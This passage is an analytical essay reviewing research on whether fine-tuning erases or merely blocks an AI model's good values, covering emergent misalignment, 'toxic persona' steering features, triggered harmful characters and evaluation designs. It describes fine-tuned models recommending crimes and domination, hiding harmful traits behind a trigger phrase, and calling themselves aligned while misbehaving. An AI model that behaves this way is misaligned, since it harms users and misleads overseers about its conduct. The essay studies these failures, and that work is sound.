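Ji and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage initially lost the effects of that training faster, and ended up with worse scores. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. The researchers' theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and they haven't tested it across the full course of pretraining and safety training.

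One might conclude that a model's only standing dispositions come from pretraining. Safety training would then hold down a tendency that was there all along, like the stone on Aristotle's wineskin, and a model's honesty would only ever be an obstacle to some other tendency.

I'd resist that conclusion on two grounds.

The first is that springing back concerns what a model would become after more training, while a disposition is a readiness to respond as things are now. An annealed glass joint isn't fragile, even if careless reheating would make it brittle again. Audi's distinction also applies, since being easy to turn into a liar is different from already being disposed to lie.

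Pretraining teaches a network to write like both honest people and swindlers, so a model that returned fully to its pretrained state would be ready to do either. Elasticity therefore suggests that safety training is fragile, but it isn't evidence that the underlying model is dishonest.

### Keeping a representation and keeping a value

These studies of rules, features and knowledge do not show that a model that stops being honest probably still has an underlying tendency to be honest, because a model could represent the truth perfectly well without any tendency to tell it.

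The case closest to honesty comes from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They divide honesty into recognising whether one can answer a question and saying so when one can't. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, it became much more likely to invent answers to questions that had none. Yet probes they had trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned one. They conclude that the model kept its self-knowledge but lost the ability to express it.

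That may be right, but a swindler also needs the part that survived, since he has to know that the share he is selling is worthless. Honesty depends on this knowledge affecting what a person says, and on Shi and colleagues' own account the fine-tuning damaged that connection. The value itself would have survived only if the signal still pushed the answer towards honesty, even if something else then blocked or outweighed it.

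Their evidence of recovery doesn't settle whether the basis was erased. The model's honesty rebounded after only 60 steps of training on examples of honest answers, which suggests it had little to relearn. But some of the improvement seems to be just more refusal. On questions about things that don't exist, the training raised the model's score for picking out unanswerable questions from 35 to 68, while the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from about 14 percentage points to 9. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question scores 67. This is the same mistake as dropping the minus sign in the small network.

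Shi and colleagues' own repair worked better. They restored the weights in selected parts of the model to what they were before fine-tuning, with a small correction, and the difference in refusal rates rose to about 36 points. This helps locate the damage. But copying old weights back can restore a tendency that was gone, so the result doesn't show that the tendency survived the fine-tuning.

A surviving representation may not have been involved in the original behaviour. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorised text, such as a software licence that one small model can recite. Their probe could tell memorised passages from close paraphrases, even for passages it hadn't seen in training. When they removed the direction the probe was reading, its advantage over a control comparison fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at that point in the network, but the model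 still recited almost as well as before. In a separate test on a small network, five unlearning methods changed what the network wrote but left the trace perfectly readable.

Probe results can also be misread when researchers compare an honest model with a copy trained to give wrong answers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a probe can distinguish the two models' activity almost perfectly. As the paper points out, this shows that the training reorganised the model's activity. It doesn't show that the dishonest copy still represents the right answer and suppresses it.

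### Bad tendencies can survive too

Everything that favours the survival of a silenced good tendency applies equally to a bad one. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested both. In one experiment they trained models to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe answers until they were about as safe as at the start, then on safe answers again. In another they did the same with harmful advice, using correct advice to reverse it.

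Both tendencies faded quickly under the opposite training. They came back faster if the first round of training had been longer, even though the models had returned to nearly the same measured behaviour in between. A few steps of harmful training brought the harmful behaviour back.

The earlier training also had a lasting effect on the models' probabilities. In one run, a small model gave each token of the safe answers a typical probability of about 25% before any safety training. This rose to about 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training and enough unsafe training to cancel its visible effect. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain a difference that depends on how long the earlier training lasted. Some of the difference might come from familiarity with the wording, though, since a single other model had written all the safe answers. A model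 can assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a safe answer without being any more disposed to give one.

Suppose the brokerage, after a scandal, retrains its model to be honest about the share. If the dishonest model's quick relearning of honesty showed that it had kept a disposition to be honest, the same test could show that the retrained model has kept a disposition to be dishonest. A model might have both dispositions, so before trusting it, one would also need to know what else has survived training and what would bring it out.

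Developers may be more likely to remove something for good if they change where in the model they intervene. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased knowledge of topics such as Harry Potter from Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained it on a few paragraphs about the topic. With earlier methods, the model's accuracy on four-option questions recovered to between 70% and 76%. With a method that also edited the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model, accuracy reached only 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The method finds tokens that are specific to a topic, such as those in "Hogwarts", and subtracts what they have in common. Deceit has no vocabulary of its own, so the method may not work on a tendency to deceive.

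## Does a model made harmful by narrow training lose its good values?

If a brokerage fine-tunes a model on bad financial advice to make it sell one share, the training can also change how the model answers questions unrelated to money. It may recommend crimes or call for enslaving people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

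Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a hidden security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

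*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the experiment's two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly harmful, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching examples contain nearly the same code as the examples that caused the broader harm, so writing insecure code can't be enough to cause it. The two sets differ in what they suggest about the writer, since giving a flawed program to a class that asked for one is helpful and slipping one to a customer isn't.

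The teaching control doesn't always work, though. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller open model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the teaching version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

There are at least three possible accounts of what happens to a model's good values. Fine-tuning may have erased them. The model may also still have them, but fine-tuning has strengthened a rival persona that blocks them. Or, as the persona selection model suggests, they may only ever have been traits of one character, the Assistant. In that case, a different character is now answering, and neither that character nor the network itself ever had those values.

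If the values were erased, relearning them should take the model about as long as learning them did the first time. If they are blocked, removing the rival persona should restore good conduct, and we might see the model start towards a good answer before something diverts it. If another character has replaced the Assistant, good conduct should return quickly once the Assistant is back, but the Assistant's values shouldn't be active in the meantime. Quick recovery is therefore evidence against erasure, but it is consistent with both blocking and replacement.

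### A feature for a villain

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

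They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into directions called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. It produced about 2.1 million features. They picked the ones that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each.

The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that steering almost completely suppressed the harm in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

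Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening one of the bad characters a model learned in pretraining helps it predict bad advice, but also makes it behave badly in other ways. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models they had rewarded for wrong answers.

They also tried the harmful fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. So the fine-tuning must do more than undo what safety training taught. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers, the versions without safety training became more misaligned, so the conclusion is less clear there.

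If a toxic persona is blocking good values, steering the model away from it should bring good conduct back, and it mostly did. But Wang and colleagues' measure counts only answers that are malicious or promote illegal or unethical acts. A model with no regard for anyone could score zero by giving harmless advice, such as suggesting freelance work. So the steering results show that the persona contributes to the harm, but not that regard for users has returned.

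### Recovery in 120 examples

Wang and colleagues also retrained the insecure-code model on good examples. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

It would be surprising for so few examples to restore good values that had been erased. The health advice is the better evidence, because it contains no lessons about world domination or Ponzi schemes. It resembles the earlier case in which the brokerage's model becomes honest about the share after training on arithmetic. But good health advice, unlike arithmetic, shows a decent adviser at work, and the model could learn to imitate one.

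The recovery was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad harm while leaving more of the habit of writing insecure code.

Further training can also hide a harmful tendency without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a finding that later harmless fine-tuning can hide emergent misalignment from general tests, even though the model still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

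In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 500 harmful replies to prompts that began with a trigger phrase, and 500 good replies to the same prompts without it. The models showed little sign of the harmful trait until the trigger appeared. Su and colleagues distinguish a model's *character*, the lasting disposition it has learned, from its *persona*, the way this disposition shows in conversation. In their view, the trigger brings out a harmful character that the model already had.

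One could also say that these models have good values with an exception for the trigger. Their good conduct on ordinary prompts fits either description, as does GPT-4o's good conduct after 120 examples.

### Turning the assistant back up

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many were related to answering questions and giving advice. The one whose activity fell the most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the researchers call it the "assistant persona" feature. When they steered the misaligned models towards it, misalignment and the rate of incoherent answers both fell below 1% in all of them.

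This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not completely erase the models' good values. The direction comes from an analysis of the pretrained model, and the fine-tuned models still gave good answers in response to it, so whatever turns that direction into good conduct seems to have survived.

It is less clear that anything was blocking the model's good values. The signal for the assistant persona was weaker, so the process that leads to a good answer may hardly have begun. That fits a change of character at least as well as it fits blocked values.

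OpenAI also found that many of the assistant features that restored good conduct had only a limited ability to cause harmful behavior when researchers turned them down in the original model. Features for misaligned personas had strong effects both ways: turning them up made the original model harmful, and turning them down restored good conduct in the harmful one. If missing good values were enough to cause emergent misalignment, turning down the assistant features should have produced more of it. Emergent misalignment seems to require active misaligned-persona features as well. However, researchers turned down only one feature at a time, and the original model's good conduct may not depend on any single feature.

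### Removing a persona before and after training

Nadaf made the most direct attempt to remove a rival persona. Nadaf used one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and identified the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. To do this, Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker.

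These differences gave four directions for each of four topics, in a part of the model's activity that has 5,120 dimensions. The directions for different topics overlapped by 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random directions. The model therefore seemed to represent a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the subject was code or sport.

Nadaf then removed the shared persona directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tune, and in a separate test added them to the model without fine-tuning.

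| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tune | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout the fine-tune | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout the fine-tune | 27.5% |
| No fine-tune, persona directions added at the strongest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

The fall to zero is little evidence of whether harmful fine-tuning normally creates a blocker or erases the good values. The removal may have prevented either one, and the model would behave well in both cases.

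The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training examples. Nadaf acknowledges that it may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character, or perhaps any character.

Adding the persona is more informative because it left the model's weights unchanged. Any good values in those weights were still there while almost half of the model's answers were misaligned. A model can therefore behave this way without its values being erased, either because a persona is masking them or because another character is speaking. But a fine-tuned model might behave the same way for a different reason.

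The clearest test is to remove the persona *after* the harmful fine-tune, without retraining. If the persona alone were blocking the model's good values, removing it should restore them completely. Nadaf removed it while the fine-tuned model was answering, which reduced misalignment by 36%, enough to lower a rate of 27.7% to about 18%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

The persona directions account for about a third of the harm in the finished model. The same persona might cause the rest through other routes, or the removal might have been too weak. Fine-tuning might also have damaged the good values while strengthening a rival. Nadaf's measurement doesn't distinguish these explanations, and the partial recovery is weaker support for a blocked value than the fall to zero might suggest.

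There is some evidence that different harmful fine-tunes share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked a model's attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another, by their connection to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tune. This makes a shared rival persona more plausible, but it doesn't show what that persona would do to the model's good values.

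### Uncovering good conduct or installing it

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) extended the work on single features to four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering with one feature often brought them close to their normal behaviour.

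For example, steering the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced its bad answers from 55 of 240 (22.92%) to four (1.67%). The test has eight questions, each answered 30 times. The comparison model, fine-tuned on good medical advice, gave one bad answer. Results were less reliable for models trained on bad security advice.

A small nudge like this could have uncovered good values, or it could have produced good conduct in a model that had lost them. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the most effective features was for polite expressions of uncertainty, and it reduced misalignment on medical advice from 27.50% to 1.25%. Perhaps politeness brings back the whole Assistant, including its concern for the patient. It may also just be hard to express harmful goals in a tentative and courteous tone.

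Steering can also make an aligned model behave badly. Vetter and colleagues used a feature for a harmful persona to get an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B to give misaligned answers 62% of the time. Harmful fine-tuning had never raised that rate above 35%. Few people would conclude that steering had merely uncovered malice that was in the aligned model all along. If steering added the bad conduct, it can presumably add good conduct to a bad model too.

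Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting one harmful feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to around 1% on all three subjects. But even subtraction may not pass Tugby's test for an inner obstacle, which asks whether one can remove the obstacle without adding anything. Steering subtracts a chosen amount, whatever the feature's current level. If the feature is at 2 and the researcher subtracts 5, it ends up at −3, which may be a level the model would never reach by itself.

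Subtraction can also increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think the model compensated for the steering. Steering during fine-tuning differs from steering a finished model, but the result is another reason not to treat subtraction as simple removal.

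Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found a lot of writing about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents, even after light editing, didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same themes produced it in up to 10.83% of answers. One explanation is that only the question-and-answer format presents the assistant as this sort of character, though the difference might also come from the style of machine-written text.

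If that is right, neither "erased" nor "blocked" describes the result very well. The network could still produce the old Assistant with its values, but it now produces a different character in the Assistant role.

### A mirage in the answer lengths

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched one open model's training between risky and safe financial advice, and the results made the evidence from quick recovery look weaker. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model. It then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, as though it had recovered its good values and become immune to losing them.

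Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match and ran the experiment again, the realigned model became misaligned when it was shown the risky advice again. They conclude that apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. But the experiments most clearly show that the realigned model's immunity to the risky advice disappeared, since the models could still move back and forth between good and bad conduct.

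Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues generated for their own study, not in the data behind the earlier results. This is fair, so the experiment doesn't refute OpenAI's result with 120 examples. But the experiment does show how easily the effect of a superficial feature of the data can be mistaken for the return of a robust value.

A blocked value that training had uncovered might resist a second round of harmful training more than a missing value that training had only just taught. With the lengths matched, the result suggests that the value had been missing, but only weakly, because a new obstacle could also block an old value. A model that simply changes character according to its latest examples would also behave this way.

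Rao and colleagues also gave the misaligned models a standard test of compliance with openly harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. The models' responses to harmful questions were largely unaffected, even though they gave harmful answers to harmless ones. At least one part of their good conduct seems to have survived without any repair, but it may be a separate habit of refusing rather than a general concern about harm that has stopped working in other situations.

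*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of emergent misalignment can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. It also describes why the effects of narrow training spread so widely as an open question.

### When the range of characters shrinks

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) argues that the model's whole set of personas deteriorates. Talk of rival personas suggests instead that a harmful persona has taken over while the others remain intact but inactive.

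Researchers had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Its answers also became less consistent within the same role. In 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and question, the highest and lowest of the ten ratings were at least four points apart, which never happened with the original model.

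Much of this wasn't specific to harmful training. Fine-tuning on *secure* code raised the share of extreme ratings to 48%. Across four model families, a measure of consistency fell by 60% on average after secure code and by 75% after insecure code. Insecure code did extra damage in these experiments, but less than it appears from the raw figures.

Costa and Vicente also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-235B, as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences between characters effectively used:

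*effective number of directions = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)*

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If four directions each have a variation of 1, the result is 16/4 = 4. If one direction has all four units, the result is 16/16 = 1. Shifting every character towards villainy by the same amount would leave the result unchanged, so such a shift can't explain a fall. At the model's last layer, the result was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. That drop was about seven percentage points larger than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only about half a percentage point.

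If a rival were merely blocking the good values, the model should still be able to play other characters, including decent ones, as well as before. Instead, the fine-tuned model was worse at keeping characters distinct and steady, which is some evidence that fine-tuning erased something. But a model could lose some of that ability without losing its regard for other people.

The questionnaire results also count against the idea that these models are simply playing a villain. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept those ratings high when they weren't playing a role. This doesn't show that their good values survived, because their ratings for other moral concerns were also broadly high, so the results don't indicate that they care about anything in particular.

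### Harmful models that describe themselves as good

Some misaligned models still describe themselves as the Assistant would. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more.

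Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when models in this second group answered each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

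(Taking the worst of ten raises these figures a good deal. If a model had a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, it would give at least one in ten attempts on about 89% of questions.)

The two groups also differed when asked whether they would be more likely to give their own answer or an alternative. The model trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was nearly harmless, but 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The model trained on financial advice chose its own very harmful answers 99% of the time.

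The financial model is what we would expect if a villain had replaced the Assistant, because it acts badly and describes itself as bad. The insecure-code model looks more like someone with a blocked value, who has an honest picture of how she ought to behave but behaves differently. But it could still describe itself as good even if its good values were missing. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves mostly reflect what AI assistants in general are like, and training on flawed programs wouldn't necessarily change those descriptions.

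Weckauff and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for this less flattering explanation. Inside each model, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction that tracked self-assessment. The two can apparently vary independently, so a model can still describe itself as good without that description affecting its conduct. The study doesn't establish that the insecure-code model has lost its good values, but the model's favourable self-assessment is poor evidence that it has kept them.

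The contrast between the groups also makes a single explanation less likely. Training on bad financial advice might replace the Assistant with a fairly consistent villain, while training on insecure code might keep much of the Assistant and change only some of its behavior.

### Good pretraining gave no protection

If fine-tuning erases good values, we might expect a model that learned them more thoroughly to keep them longer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining data consisted of artificial documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations.

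When the models had to choose between a good and a bad action in imagined scenarios, the one trained on these extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. It kept an advantage after both went through the same training as assistants.

But the advantage didn't protect the model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and every one became broadly misaligned. No version of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After the financial advice, the model that had read about well-behaved AI systems recommended absolute censorship to a would-be ruler of the world.

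This is consistent with a blocked value, since a mask can work as well on a strong disposition as on a weak one. It is harder to reconcile with gradual erasure, because several billion words' worth of extra teaching did not reliably delay or reduce the harm. The comparison would be more informative if it included how quickly each model recovered, as a well-learned value that was only blocked might return sooner.

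Another possible explanation doesn't require the model to have acquired a deep value. The documents may have taught it what AI assistants typically do when the stakes are high. The reckless financial advice may then have taught it that *this* assistant is a different sort of character, which a model can learn without forgetting what it had read about good assistants.

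## Which tests can separate a blocked value from a missing one?

Psychologists face a similar problem with abilities. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they didn't know that things fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to explain the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what a creature knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when the occasion calls for that knowledge. Babies have poor control of their hands, so a dropped toy reveals little about what they know. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall.

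Removing an obstacle can also confirm that something is missing. A chimpanzee might fail to speak English only because its vocal tract can't make the sounds, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some signs but never the grammar, and his trainers turned out to have been cueing him. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

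Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they describe three things that can hide it:

- *Extra demands in the task.* A model may do badly when someone asks it which of two sentences is better English, yet assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied".
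- *Too little computation.* One experimental model filled in a blank wrongly after a few rounds of internal processing and correctly after more.
- *Interference from another process.* Some small networks had already learned a general method of addition, but answers they had memorised earlier still got in the way on new sums.

A test's answer format could hide a value. If an evaluator demands one-word answers, a model can't point out that her question rests on a false claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model can't reply in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

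*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that a supposed limit on performance needs independent evidence, because otherwise people can use it to excuse any theory's failures. Likewise, someone who says that a role is blocking a model's honesty needs evidence about the role other than the lie it is supposed to explain.

### Why values are harder than abilities

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, a model is trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require the model to have a will. One can check this by changing the input. If the question is 23 + 34, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model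 told to answer 57 to every question also gets this sum right, but it isn't adding, because it would still answer 57 if the numbers changed.

The check works for honesty. Suppose a customer tells an insurer's model that his policy covers flood damage when it doesn't. If the model corrects him because the claim is false, it should stop correcting him when the evaluator rewrites the policy to cover floods, but not when she changes only how politely he makes the claim.

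The definition doesn't work for honesty because it uses the word "tries". A swindler could tell the truth if he tried, so he has the competence, but he lacks the value, since valuing honesty is largely a matter of trying to be honest. An evaluator who tells a model to be honest may therefore supply the value she is testing for, whereas a psychologist can get a baby to watch a puppet show without teaching it about gravity.

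Obstacles also count differently for values than for skills. A student who fails an algebra exam because of nerves still knows algebra, but a woman who lies whenever she is nervous is to that extent less honest, because part of being honest is telling the truth when it is hard. Millière and Rathkopf treat an obstacle as separate from a competence if the two are conceptually independent. A one-word limit on answers is independent of honesty, but a wish to please the customer isn't, because valuing honesty consists in giving it due weight against such wishes. An order to play a role lies somewhere between these two cases.

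The tests below all use the same invented case. An insurer's model used to correct customers who were wrong about their policies. The insurer then fine-tuned it on sales calls and, on the same day, gave it the role of a cheerful clerk called Robin. Since then, the model has not corrected such mistakes. The role may be blocking a value that the model still has, or the fine-tuning may have erased that value.

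### Remove the suspected blocker

The evaluator asks the same questions with and without the Robin role. If the role is blocking the value, corrections should return as soon as the evaluator removes the role, without any teaching. If the fine-tuning erased the value, corrections should stay rare even without the role.

She has to be careful to remove nothing else. Deleting three paragraphs about Robin also makes the prompt shorter, so a fairer comparison replaces them with three paragraphs about something irrelevant, such as the office's opening hours. She also has to check the rest of the prompt, because if the company's standard prompt begins by calling the model a truthful assistant, that sentence may cause the corrections.

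Another control is a model of the same design that never learned to correct customers. If that model also starts correcting them when Robin is removed from the prompt, the new prompt does more than remove an obstacle. Even with these controls, the test can't rule out a built-in exception for roles, as the swindler case showed.

### Raise the stakes

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary system that is biased towards red things and has to pick the pot with more money in it. The red pot holds $100. Even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong bias does if it holds $200. The bias can therefore be measured by how much money the blue pot must hold before the system chooses it.

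In the same way, the evaluator can vary whether the customer's mistake will cost him $10, $1,000 or his house. In the earlier illustration with weights and gates, an outweighed value won once the stakes were high enough, while a blocked value and a missing one both stayed silent. Raising the stakes therefore does little to separate blocked from missing while Robin is in place. It does more once Robin is gone. A model whose value was blocked should then correct customers more often when they have more to lose. A model that corrects a trivial slip and a ruinous one equally often may have only a habit of correcting. (If it already corrects nearly every error, she needs harder cases, where something else speaks against a correction.)

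The control is a story that is just as alarming but gives the model no extra reason to correct the customer. For example, the customer's house has burned down, his policy covers fire, and his only mistake is about the colour of the claim form. If the model makes more corrections here too, it is responding to the drama. High stakes can also make a scenario look invented, which causes separate problems.

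### Vary the case and map the failures

Michael Smith argued that a capacity shows itself across a range of cases, and the same goes for a value. The evaluator might write 600 questions that vary the role, the subject, the customer's tone and the length of the conversation. She first checks in a neutral setting that the model knows the facts, because it can't correct a customer's mistake if it makes the same one.

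If the Robin role is blocking the value, the model's failures to correct errors should appear across subjects when it plays Robin, and less often when the prompt describes the role only faintly. If the value is missing, the failures should occur where there are gaps in what the model learned. For example, it might let errors about insurance stand, with or without the Robin role, and still correct errors about geography.

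Half of the questions should contain a true claim and half a false one. A model that corrects 270 of 300 false claims looks honest if it also "corrects" 15 of the 300 true ones, but if it "corrects" 240 of them, its corrections barely depend on whether the claim is true.

The map should also include customers with different beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to tell is to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model that cares whether customers are misled should treat a man who wrongly believes he has flood cover differently from one who is joking about it, whereas a model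 that just reacts to the words "flood cover" will correct them both.

Like the removal test, though, the map can't tell a mask from an exception.

### Teach the behaviour again

In the relearning test, the evaluator trains a copy of the model to correct customers again, with Robin still in place, and counts the examples it needs. She gives the same training to a comparison model that starts with the same behavior but never had the value. If the insurer's model has a blocked value, it should usually need fewer examples than the comparison model.

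A comparison model that never had the value is hard to find. Any large model's training data includes a great deal of text about people correcting one another, so "never had the value" can only mean that nobody trained the model to act on it. One candidate is a version of the same network from before its training as an assistant, given the same fine-tuning on sales calls.

The result can mislead even with a good comparison. Relearning speed depends partly on how strongly training has suppressed the behaviour, as the grammar experiments showed. A difference in answer length once made a model seem to have recovered its values, so the examples need to match in length and tone. The evaluator should also teach both models something unrelated, such as ending every reply with the date. If the insurer's model learns that faster too, it may just learn faster in general.

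How far the lesson spreads can help separate a blocked value from a missing one. If she teaches only corrections about floods, and the insurer's model also starts correcting errors about dental cover while the comparison model doesn't, the insurer's model probably didn't learn all of its new behavior from the flood examples.

### Intervene inside the model

An evaluator with access to the weights can look for the obstacle directly. She records the model's internal activity while it corrects customers in ordinary conversations and works out which steps lead to a correction. Then she checks whether those steps begin when Robin lets an error pass. If they begin and a later step diverts them, disabling the later step should bring the corrections back. If they never begin even though the model has registered the error, the value is probably missing for such cases.

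An intervention can produce a behaviour as well as release a blocked one, though, as with steering towards a harmful persona. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that activity in Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model, fell into one region during refusals and another during compliant answers. They call these regions basins because the network's later layers tend to draw nearby activity into them. Pushing the activity into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. A push that gets Robin to correct a customer may likewise have moved the model's activity into a region that produces corrections, whatever the model's values.

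This is why it is important to test cases where the value shouldn't affect the model's response. The evaluator applies the same intervention when the customer is right, when he is joking, and when he has made no claim at all. If the intervention has unblocked the model's honesty, these conversations should change little. If it makes the model contradict customers who are right, it has the same fault as dropping the minus sign in the small network that lost its detector. The evaluator should also try random changes of the same size and apply the intervention to the comparison model. If corrections appear just as readily in that model, the intervention is producing them.

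### Disturb a model and let it recover

Zare proposes starting with a model that behaves well and pushing its internal activity away from the value for a sustained period. Researchers would then stop and see whether the model recovers in contexts that resemble the original one but don't repeat its prompt or any cue that would reward good behaviour.

Recovery alone would prove little because, as Zare points out, any system drifts back when the pushing stops. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues found give a reason to expect this in a network. When they fed the network artificial activity, it seemed to move from layer to layer towards the kind of activity that real text produces. They compare the effect to a dead trout, whose body can swim upstream in turbulent water. A network could also return to normal passively, without having a value that brings it back.

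Zare's test includes a second system that behaves the same way in ordinary evaluations but for a different reason, such as a prompt or training that taught it to recognise evaluations. If both systems recover equally well, the test hasn't distinguished a standing disposition from an imitation. Zare adds that a vicious disposition could recover as reliably as a virtuous one, so researchers have to judge separately whether the behaviour that returns is good.

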